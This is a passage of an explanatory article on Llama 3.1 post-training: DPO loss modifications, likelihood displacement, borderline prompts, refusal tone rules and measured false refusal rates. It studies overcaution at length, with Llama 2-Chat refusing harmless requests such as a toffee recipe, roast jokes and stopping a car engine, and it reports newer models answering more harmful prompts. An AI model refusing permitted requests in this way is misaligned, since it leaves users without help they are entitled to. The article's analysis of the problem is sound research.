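$$\tilde{\Delta}(y) = \sum_{t \notin F} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The formatting tokens remain in the model's input, so later predictions still depend on them. But DPO no longer directly raises or lowers their probabilities, and the model mostly keeps the stopping behaviour it learned in SFT.

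*AlphaToken* (2026) describes another way to mask tokens, in a method that trains only on the most informative ones. The method calculates the weight $w$ from the complete responses and applies the mask only to the token-level pushes. If Meta had done this, termination tokens would still affect how strongly DPO trains on each pair. Meta says it masks the tokens "in the loss", which suggests that they affect neither the weight nor the pushes, but it doesn't give a formula.

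Masking also discards some useful information. Suppose the user asks for a one-word answer, the chosen response is "Paris." and the rejected one is "Paris. It lies on the Seine." The shared text "Paris." cancels in the loss, which leaves only the end-of-turn token in the chosen response, and the model should learn to produce that token at that point. Masking removes it, so the loss only lowers the probability of the unnecessary sentence. This still helps, since lowering the probability of "It" leaves more probability for stopping, but it also leaves more for every other continuation.

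### Likelihood displacement

Meta's other change has nothing to do with special tokens. It addresses the weakness that the DPO loss can improve while both log-ratios fall.

Suppose that during training the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (-5 - (-15)) = 1$, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the chosen response is now only about 1/150 as likely as it was at the start. Over a response of 284 tokens, that is a fall of less than 2 per cent in the average token's probability, so it would be easy to miss.

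Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after DPO the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply on test data too, not just on the training set.

The DPO loss doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that the chosen response loses. If a paraphrase of the chosen response gains it, no harm is done. The shift is more dangerous in maths, where, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses are correct. A correct solution that loses probability is therefore likely to lose it to wrong ones.

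### The NLL term and what Meta left open

To counter this, Meta added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is the ordinary SFT loss applied to the chosen response, with a coefficient of 0.2. It gave two purposes for the term: to maintain the desired formatting, and to prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely. With both changes, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\tilde{\Delta}(y_c) - \tilde{\Delta}(y_r)]\big) \; - \; 0.2\, \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

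with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The right-hand term is written here as a sum over all the tokens in the chosen response. Meta doesn't say whether it used the sum or divided it by the length of the response. It describes its term as "similar to" that of an earlier paper, which did divide by length.

At the start of training, DPO raises the log-probability of each token in the chosen response with a weight of $\beta w = 0.05$. If Meta summed the NLL term over tokens, it adds a weight of 0.2, four times DPO's. If Meta divided the sum by length, the added weight in a 284-token response is about 0.0007, roughly a seventieth of DPO's.

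In the example above, where the chosen log-probability fell by 5, the summed version would add 1.0 to the loss. This is more than the 0.38 reduction in the DPO loss, so the total loss would rise and training would discourage the change. The length-normalised version would add only 0.004.

However, even a weak NLL term can matter in a long training run, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the NLL term's coefficient stays fixed. With length normalisation, the NLL term's gradient on the chosen response would exceed DPO's at a margin of about 4.9.

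Meta also doesn't say whether it masked formatting tokens in the NLL term. Leaving them unmasked would make sense, because the NLL term raises the probability of stopping after the chosen response without lowering it after the rejected one. It would also restore the missing signal in the "Paris." example. Meta's remark about maintaining formatting is consistent with leaving them unmasked, but "formatting" could equally mean visible features such as lists and headings.

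An NLL term isn't the only way to protect the chosen response. Pal and colleagues proposed a variant called DPO-Positive in their 2024 paper *Smaug*. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a penalty of this kind, which enters the comparison inside the DPO loss:

$$-\max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and grows as its probability falls below that level. An NLL term, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the chosen response even when it hasn't fallen below that level. In the running example the penalty is 5. With a weight of 1, and multiplied by $\beta$ like the log-ratios, it cuts the margin from 1 to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.47. That is still lower than the loss at the start, so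 the penalty needs a weight above 2 for this change to increase the loss.

### How much does the NLL term help?

The best evidence for the NLL term comes from the paper Meta cites for it, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). They started from the 70B Llama 2 chat model and sampled up to 30 solutions to each problem. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, and trained on the pairs with DPO plus an NLL term divided by length. They tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and settled on 1.

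The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after one round of training. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, ARC-Challenge of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH of competition problems.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
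| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the NLL term to DPO raised accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 5.3 on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. After three further rounds, the GSM8K score was 81.6 per cent.

These results suggest that the NLL term is useful even when a model has already been fine-tuned on good responses, as Meta's had before DPO. SFT on the chosen solutions followed by plain DPO did worse than SFT alone on both maths tests, so DPO seems to have undone some of what the model had learned in SFT. When Pang and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model but included the NLL term in DPO, they got 73.1 per cent on GSM8K, the same score as with the NLL term and no SFT stage.

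Each part of the loss also offsets a weakness in the other. SFT on chosen solutions alone raised the probability of rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones, presumably because right and wrong solutions to a problem share most of their wording. Combining the two losses raised the probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

Likelihood displacement explains only part of the NLL term's benefit. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO, and the NLL term reversed this. But on MATH and ARC-Challenge, the chosen solutions became slightly more likely even without the term. Plain DPO still didn't improve performance on MATH, while SFT alone achieved most of the combined loss's improvement. On MATH problems, the NLL term may have helped mainly by training the model further on correct solutions.

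Meta used a lower coefficient, 0.2, than any that Pang and colleagues tried, and its pairs covered all kinds of requests, most of which have no single right answer. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear how well their method would work on such requests. They also say the NLL term may not be necessary when the training responses come from other models, as some of Meta's did. Their experiment makes it likely that the term helped Llama 3.1 with maths, but gives little evidence about its effect on ordinary conversation.

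### When displacement reverses what the model learned

Razin and colleagues studied where the lost probability goes. They began with the simplest case, training a model on one prompt with two single-token responses. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement.

Training the 8B Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, on average over ten runs. This was harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. But training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never". The two responses meant nearly the same thing, so making "Yes" less likely also weakened much of what made "Sure" likely.

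They then derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

The first part is large when the model represents the two responses similarly, and this similarity also caused the problem in the end-of-turn calculation. Subtracting the second part compares this overlap with the size of the chosen response's own representation.

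To test the score, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of CHES and ran DPO on each group. The chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost it in those with high scores, with larger losses as the score rose. Pal and colleagues had attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits, but the number of edits didn't predict displacement in this test, because two responses can use different words and still have nearly the same representation in the model.

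The most worrying result was that DPO training meant to increase refusals reduced them. Razin and colleagues tried to make the 8B Llama 3 assistant from April 2024 refuse more of the unsafe requests in a test set called SORRY-Bench. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B, a small Google model.

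This probably happened because the models already refused most of the requests. In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model had picked the preferred one. DPO therefore mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and the probability shifted to answers that complied.

Adding an SFT term to the loss, much like Meta's NLL term, prevented the fall. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising the refusal rate well above its starting point. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

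This suggests that both Meta's loss and its filtering of preference pairs mattered. Discarding similar responses and weak preferences should remove many pairs of nearly equivalent refusals. But Meta doesn't say how it measured similarity, and a filter based on wording might miss pairs that CHES would identify. Edited responses are also likely to be very similar to their originals, so the NLL term would have been especially useful if Meta used such pairs in DPO.

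### Later tests and alternatives

More recent work shows that keeping the chosen response probable doesn't prevent every kind of damage. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4B Qwen model on questions about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. Over eight runs, the chosen responses stayed about as likely as at the start, and more than 96 per cent of the margin's growth came from making the rejected responses less likely.

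The effect varied widely across three tasks with strict output formats. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points when the model had to extract three fields from a document, 3.52 points when it had to write a tool call, and 30 points when it had to answer with one of five fixed labels. Part of the 30-point drop came from a temporary surge in outputs that broke the format.

The NLL term, which Meta says maintains formatting, can only reinforce formats that appear in the chosen responses, and none of Yuan's preference pairs contained bare labels. Their absence can't fully explain the damage, since the pairs didn't contain the extraction format either, and extraction survived. There was also no run without the SFT term, so the damage might have been greater without it. Meta's preference data was far more varied than Yuan's 549 training pairs, which should make such gaps rarer.

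The evidence on repetition, the failure that led Meta to mask termination tokens, is weaker. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce repetition in a 27B model with length-normalised DPO and an NLL coefficient of 0.2. The share of bad samples fell from 11.9 to 7.7 per cent. But the average response grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, and accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7 to 80.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct responses before DPO brought accuracy back to 92.7 per cent. Only the logs of this experiment survive, so it merely suggests that an NLL term alone doesn't stop responses from running on.

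Other researchers have changed DPO itself instead of adding a term to it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of how far the policy has moved. It proves a condition that a measure must meet to prevent displacement, and builds a loss, SquaredPO, from one that meets it. In experiments, SquaredPO clearly reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. But the condition isn't known to be sufficient, so a loss that meets it may still make chosen responses less probable.

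At least one other developer has adopted Meta's version almost unchanged. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) covers models with 35 and 115 billion parameters. Their DPO stage used 98,273 preference pairs, with the same $\beta$ of 0.1, the same NLL coefficient of 0.2 and a mask on termination tokens. The report calls the NLL term crucial for performance and repeats Meta's explanation of conflicting objectives as fact, but its account of DPO gives no results with either change removed.

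The TeleChat developers used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a twentieth of Meta's, and Pang and colleagues used $7 \times 10^{-7}$. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across models and batch sizes, but Meta's was high by these standards. A higher learning rate would make any imbalance in the pushes on termination tokens build up faster, so it may have caused some of the instability that Meta fixed by changing the loss.

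## How were borderline prompts and tone rules used in safety training?

Meta used borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to teach Llama 3.1 when to answer. It used tone rules to improve the wording of the model's refusals. Meta had tested Llama 2 on borderline prompts and found that models trained on more safety data wrongly refused more of them. For Llama 3.1, it added such prompts to the SFT and DPO data. Meta published no figures that isolate their effect, but an independent experiment on another model supports the approach. Meta doesn't claim that the tone rules reduced refusals, although a 2026 study suggests that the wording of refusals in training data can affect how often a model refuses.

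### False refusals in Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of Llama 2 to see how safety data changes a model. Each used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, responses to risky prompts got much better scores from the safety reward model, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

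Versions of the model trained on more safety data answered some harmless questions more cautiously, so the team measured how often this happened. They counted a false refusal when the model turned down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. Refusals for other reasons, such as being unable to join a video call, didn't count.

As the share of safety data grew, false refusals on ordinary prompts rose from 0.006 per cent (one case) to 0.05 per cent (eight cases). On 210 borderline prompts, they rose from 15 per cent (about 32 refusals) to 27 per cent (about 57). The problem did not show in the average helpfulness score because eight refusals among roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts hardly change an average.

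The borderline prompts contained alarming words but asked for nothing dangerous. One was "give me a recipe for Christmas Crack", which is a kind of toffee. Llama 2-Chat refused because it treated the sweet as an illegal drug. It also refused to explain how to make "a bomb drink" for a party.

Safety data probably wasn't the only cause of the refusals. The lowest refusal rate on borderline prompts was 15 per cent, and it presumably belongs to the version trained without any safety data.

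The reward models could also favour a false refusal. One prompt asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, where friends make fun of a guest of honour. The version trained on 1 per cent of the safety data wrote some jokes, which scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. The version trained on all the safety data refused, and scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness.

Under Meta's rule for combining the two scores in PPO, the jokes would get their safety score of 0.05, because it is below the 0.15 threshold. The refusal would get its helpfulness score of 0.38, or its safety score of 0.93 if the prompt carried a safety tag. Either way, PPO would make the refusal more likely.

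Another technique, context distillation, caused false refusals when the team used it on harmless prompts. The team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, generated a response, and trained the model to give that response without the instruction. When a user asked why people thought they liked fried chicken, the resulting answer was a warning against stereotypes rather than an explanation. The team therefore limited the technique to adversarial prompts, which people write to elicit harmful responses, and kept the new response only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

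In February 2024, a reporter at The Information asked Meta AI, the assistant then built on Llama 2, how to kill a car's engine. It replied that "promoting or encouraging harmful or illegal activities is not acceptable". Reuters reporters Priyanka.G and Malik (2024) wrote in *Meta plans launch of new AI language model Llama 3 in July* that Llama 2 also refused to explain how to prank a friend or win a war in The Information's tests, and that Meta planned to appoint someone to oversee tone and safety training.

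### From test set to training data

Meta began to address unnecessary refusals before Llama 3.1. When it released the first Llama 3 models in April, Meta (2024) said developers had complained that Llama 2 refused innocuous prompts. It wanted the new models to answer "How do I kill a computer program?" but not "How do I kill my neighbor?", so it trained them on examples with similarly small differences in wording. On the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta describes its July work on refusals as building on that earlier work.

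According to the Llama 3.1 paper, Meta tracked both the violation rate, which is how often a model breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate. A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero, so minimizing that rate alone would reward excessive caution. Meta wrote more than 4,000 test prompts for each language or capability, some adversarial and some borderline.

Llama 3's definition of a false refusal was broader than Llama 2's. It counted any failure to answer helpfully when a plausible, safe response was possible, which could include refusing a suspicious question that had a safe partial answer. The false refusal rates for the two generations are therefore not directly comparable.

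In Meta's example of a borderline prompt, a user asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend who always acts like the main character. A prompt asking how to steal a friend's bank card would use the same verb and also target a friend, but it would be harmful because it describes an actual theft.

Suppose the training data contains 100 prompts with the word "steal", all harmful and all followed by a refusal. The model can learn to refuse based on that word alone. If Meta adds 100 harmless prompts with the same word, each followed by a helpful answer, the word no longer predicts whether to refuse. To fit both sets, the model has to use the rest of the prompt, including what the person wants to steal.

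Ordinary helpfulness data does this less well because few everyday requests contain words like "steal" or "kill". A million questions about cooking and spreadsheets would teach the model that most requests deserve an answer, but would teach it little about how to treat requests that contain those words.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested this idea on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They wanted the model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions. Training only on refusals made it refuse far too many safe requests. In the version with the fewest unsafe responses, the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with alarming words or topics, rose from 2 to 74 per cent.

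They then turned harmful training prompts into pairs, each with a harmful paraphrase for the model to refuse and a harmless counterpart for it to answer. The table shows the effect on 1,539 pairs kept out of training.

| Prompts | Refused without pair data | Refused with pair data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful side | 91.88% | 87.72% |

Training on the pair data eliminated about 443 false refusals but also 64 correct ones, so the model answered about seven more harmless prompts for each additional harmful prompt it failed to refuse. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the harmful answers could do. The training sets also differed in other ways, so the pairs may not account for the whole change. The experiment covered only one topic and did not use DPO.

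The source of the helpful answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with checked answers from the model they were training, and XSTest refusals fell from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent. Meta had annotators write responses to safety prompts following its guidelines, but it doesn't say how many of the borderline answers came from people and how many from its own models.

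### How much borderline data did Meta use?

Meta says that SFT worked very well when it carefully balanced adversarial and borderline examples, and that it used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more challenging risk areas. It doesn't give the proportions or name those areas.

Adding more harmless examples for more challenging risks makes sense if "challenging" means that harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart. In that case, extra refusals would mainly teach the model to reject both. For example, a nurse and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a medicine is dangerous, so the model needs many examples of legitimate questions to learn which details matter. A small number would be enough for a topic where few harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

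The balance of safety and helpfulness data also depended on model size. Meta trained models on different mixes of the two and plotted each model's violation rate against its false refusal rate. The 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B models to reach comparable safety. Meta attributes this to larger models' greater ability to distinguish adversarial from borderline prompts, which lets them achieve a better combination of the two rates.

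This puts small models at a disadvantage. They need more safety data to avoid harmful answers, and in the Llama 2 experiment more safety data produced more false refusals. Borderline examples can offset some of this effect, but only if the model can learn the distinction. Meta therefore used different safety mixes for different model sizes, although the recipe was otherwise largely shared.

Meta found that safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, partly because policies have nuances specific to each language. Other languages have their own harmless expressions that use violent or criminal words, like "killing" a computer program or "stealing" a show in English. For each language, Meta added adversarial and borderline data step by step while checking both rates.

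Meta also found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. Annotators at outside vendors produced most of the data, and they made errors and applied the more nuanced policies inconsistently. Such errors do the most harm on borderline prompts. If one annotator answers the spotlight question and another refuses a nearly identical one, the model is trained to treat similar prompts in opposite ways. Meta built AI-assisted annotation tools to help catch these problems.

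### Safety DPO

After SFT, Meta reinforced the same distinction in DPO by adding adversarial and borderline examples to the preference data. Meta doesn't describe the pairs, but for a request to steal a bank card, the chosen response would presumably be a refusal and the rejected one would give instructions. For the spotlight question, the chosen response would give advice and the rejected one would be a refusal.

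DPO lowers the probability of every rejected response, so it matters that refusals appear as both chosen and rejected responses. If they appeared only as chosen responses, training would make the model more likely to refuse in general, including on harmless prompts. Borderline pairs counter this by making refusals less likely on prompts that look almost the same as harmful ones.

Meta found it particularly effective to make the two responses in a pair "nearly orthogonal in an embedding space". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows $u$ and $v$ with their cosine similarity:

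$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v \rangle}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If two polite refusals have the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, 2), their similarity is 0.96. If a list of party tips has the embedding (−1, 3), its similarity to the first refusal is 0. Nearly orthogonal responses therefore have little in common, such as a refusal and a full answer.

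The two responses in a pair like that differ almost entirely in whether they help. Two refusals might differ only by an extra apology, and training on that difference doesn't teach the model when to refuse. It may even make the model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B mostly on pairs of refusals, likelihood displacement made the model refuse fewer unsafe requests.

Orthogonal pairs should reduce that risk, because the overlap term in the CHES score is zero when the two responses' vectors are orthogonal. This assumes that Meta's embedding resembles the internal vectors that CHES uses. Meta doesn't say which embedding it used.

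Orthogonal pairs can teach the model whether to answer the spotlight question, but they are less suited to teaching it to answer without moralising. A helpful answer and the same answer with a long lecture in front of it would have similar embeddings, so Meta would tend to leave out such a pair. Meta would have to correct the moralising in other ways, such as through the wording of its SFT data.

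Meta ran several experiments to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpfulness examples in DPO. The best mix again depended on model size. Meta published neither the ratios nor the results.

None of this requires DPO. Meta could have added borderline pairs to a reward model's training data and then used PPO. A reward model that scored good roast jokes above refusals would not have penalised them as Llama 2's did. Any reduction in false refusals is therefore weak evidence that DPO works better than PPO.

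### Rules about tone

A model can refuse the right requests and still annoy people with its tone. Several of Llama 2-Chat's published refusals begin "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI" and then lecture the user. When asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a candy, the model refused and encouraged the user to seek help for addiction.

For Llama 3, Meta wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and checked that all new safety data followed it. It also revised older safety data to match. A model rewrote some responses from instructions alone, and people edited others with a model's help. Meta then used a classifier trained to judge the tone of safety responses to help select good ones.

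To make the models less apologetic, Meta also identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" across its training data and balanced the proportion of examples that contained them. It kept some of these examples because an apology is sometimes appropriate.

Meta says its work on refusal tone significantly improved the model's "verbiage", or wording. It attributes the reduction in false refusals to borderline data, and doesn't say that the tone guideline, the rewriting or the classifier made the model refuse less often. The Llama 3.1 model card also lists refusals and tone as separate aims, though it puts them under one heading. Meta didn't publish the guideline, so outsiders can't check its contents.

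### Does the wording of a refusal matter?

Tone rules could still affect false refusals as a side effect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the form of refusals in training data changes how a model treats harmless prompts. They divided a typical refusal into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a reason (counterfeiting money is illegal and can lead to severe penalties). They trained models on the same harmful prompts, paired with different parts of the refusal.

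Each training set had 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions. The models were pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, so no earlier safety training could affect the results. A larger Llama model rewrote the training responses and later judged the answers. It counted evasive answers to harmless prompts as refusals, and its verdicts closely matched those of human judges.

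The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless prompts with alarming words, so high numbers are better. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so low numbers are better.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
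| Reason, then statement | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 statements, then reason | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the request | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the refusal statement raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39 to 71 per cent on XSTest and from 41 to 60 per cent on OKTest. Across all four models, the gain on these tests was 18 to 32 points. The share of harmful requests answered rose by at most 6 points. When GPT-5.1 judged the same responses, the difference on harmful requests was at most 3 points, and neither keeping nor removing the statement was consistently safer.

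A fixed opening seems to cause much of the false refusal problem. Even opening with "Thank you for asking!", which isn't a refusal, led to many more false refusals than giving the reason alone. Varying the refusal statement helped, as did moving it to the end. A model writes from left to right, so if every safety response starts with the same words, it can learn to produce them as soon as a prompt looks risky and then continue with the rest of the refusal.

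To see what triggered refusals, Kim and Kim removed parts of each prompt and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. They inspected 79 XSTest prompts by hand. The risky word had the most influence in 48 of them for the model trained on statements and reasons, and in none for the model trained on reasons alone, which focused on meaningful content in 78.

In another experiment, the researchers added the statement only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "steal", the model answered 52 per cent of harmless questions containing it, down from 64 per cent with reasons alone. For "shoot", the figure fell from 88 to 72 per cent. The results for "money" are less clear, because the model answered far fewer of those questions whichever word the researchers chose. Each word had only 50 questions, so a drop of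 12 points means six fewer answers.

Length doesn't explain the main result. Models trained with the reason cut to a single sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, still answered far more harmless prompts than models trained on refusal statements alone. The pattern also held for models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and for up to 2,048 safety examples.

Kim and Kim's safety data contained only harmful prompts, so it didn't teach the models to answer harmless prompts that resembled them. Llama 3.1's borderline data did, and it may already have corrected much of the over-refusal that fixed openings would have caused. Kim and Kim also used only SFT, whereas Meta followed it with DPO.

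The study still makes it plausible that Meta's wording changes affected false refusals. Balancing "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" should make openings more varied, much like the condition with 15 different statements. But if the tone guideline gave every refusal the same polite opening, it could have had the opposite effect.

The form that worked best in the experiment might also have broken Meta's tone rules. It has no refusal statement, only an explanation of why the request is wrong, which can easily sound like a lecture. Meta AI's reply about the car engine had this form. The part that The Information quoted doesn't include "I can't help", only a statement that encouraging harmful activities is unacceptable.

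## Did the Llama 3 models refuse fewer harmless requests?

Llama 3 models refused far fewer harmless requests than Llama 2 models in outside tests that include both generations. On 80,000 harmless prompts, the refusal rate fell from 13.9 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 2.2 per cent for Llama 3 70B. But the newer models also answered more harmful requests, so part of the change is that they refuse less overall. Refusals had already dropped sharply in the April 2024 models, which Meta says it trained with both PPO and DPO, so abandoning PPO can't explain that drop. No published experiment separates the effects of Meta's data, algorithm, model size and refusal wording.

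### Meta's own evidence

In its April announcement, Meta said that better post-training had "substantially reduced false refusal rates". It gave no figures and didn't say how it had measured the rates.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta claims a much better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than Llama 2 had, but its refusal results don't include a Llama 2 model. Meta compared Llama 3.1 405B with three competitors on internal benchmarks. Two were complete systems accessed through an API, and the third was an open model that Meta ran itself. Meta concedes that outsiders can't reproduce the numbers and says this is why it doesn't name the competitors.

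The comparison with the open model is most informative about the 405B model itself, because neither had a separate safety filter. The 405B model broke the safety policy significantly less often than the open model but refused more harmless prompts. On questions about long documents, it did better than one of the two complete systems on both measures. It was significantly safer than the other but refused more harmless requests, both on those questions and when using web search.

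### The cost of adding a filter

Some refusals in a finished product come from a filter rather than the chat model. Meta released one such filter, Llama Guard 3, with Llama 3.1. It is an 8B model fine-tuned to recognise harmful prompts and responses, and developers can apply it to either or both. The table shows how it changed the 405B model's results in English, relative to the model alone.

| Llama Guard 3 checks | Violations | False refusals |
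|---|---|---|
| Prompts | −76% | +95% |
| Responses | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If the model alone broke policy on 5 per cent of adversarial prompts and refused 5 per cent of borderline ones, checking both inputs and outputs would change those rates to 0.7 and 10.1 per cent.

Checking only responses prevented almost as many violations as checking only prompts, but increased false refusals only about a quarter as much. This is probably because a borderline prompt can look dangerous even when its answer doesn't. For example, a question about killing a program contains a violent word, but the answer is about software.

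Across the eight languages Meta tested, checking both prompts and responses reduced violations by about 65 per cent on average and raised false refusals by about 46 per cent. English had the largest change in both.

### OR-Bench results for three generations

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones. In one example, a question about breaking into a house becomes a request from someone who has lost their keys. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe.

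This produced 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including privacy, violence and self-harm. Cui and colleagues also made a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three large models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful prompts. They scored the full set by searching responses for stock refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 to judge responses to the other two. The table shows percentages.

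| Model | Harmless prompts refused, full set | Harmless prompts refused, hard set | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5 | 87.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.9 | 91.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9 | 96.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 69.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2 | 37.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Not reported | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not reported | 6.0 | 21.0 |

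The hard set exaggerates some of these differences. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B were among the six models whose refusals determined which prompts it contained, while no Llama 3.1 model was. Llama 2 70B refused the least of the Llama 2 models on the full set but the most on the hard set, as one would expect from this kind of selection. The fall from 37.7 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 3.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B therefore probably overstates the difference between them.

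The smallest models give a fairer comparison because none of them helped select the prompts. Their refusal rate fell from 87.4 to 69.3 and then 31.0 per cent. Llama 3.1 may still have an advantage, since models from the same generation are likely to refuse similar prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B also answered many more of the harmful prompts, about 180 of the 600, compared with about 2 for Llama 2 70B. It answered 68.5 per cent of the harmful sexual prompts, 41 per cent of those about deception and 2.2 per cent of those about self-harm.

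The last column may overstate how often the newer models gave dangerous help, because a model can respond to a harmful prompt without refusing or giving the user what they asked for. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" for this reason.

### Better discrimination or just fewer refusals?

A model can refuse fewer harmless prompts because it distinguishes them better from harmful ones, or because it refuses less of everything. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no decisions, offers a rough way to separate the two:

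$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two kinds of prompt better. If a model only becomes less inclined to refuse, $z(H)$ and $z(F)$ fall by the same amount and $d'$ doesn't change.

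Applied to the hard set and the harmful prompts, the formula gives these values:

| Generation | $d'$ at 7B or 8B | $d'$ at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Llama 3 shows no clear improvement over Llama 2. The conclusion is the same with the full set of harmless prompts, where $d'$ falls from 3.6 to 3.1 for the smaller models and from 3.8 to 2.8 for the 70B models. The April models' lower refusal rate on these prompts therefore seems to reflect mostly a general shift towards answering.

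Llama 3.1 seems to separate the two kinds of prompt better, although the way the hard set was built favours it. The $d'$ calculation also assumes that both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, and it is sensitive to small changes in rates near 100 per cent. Llama 2 7B answered only two or three harmful prompts, and one more or fewer would change its $d'$ by 0.1 to 0.2.

### Other outside tests

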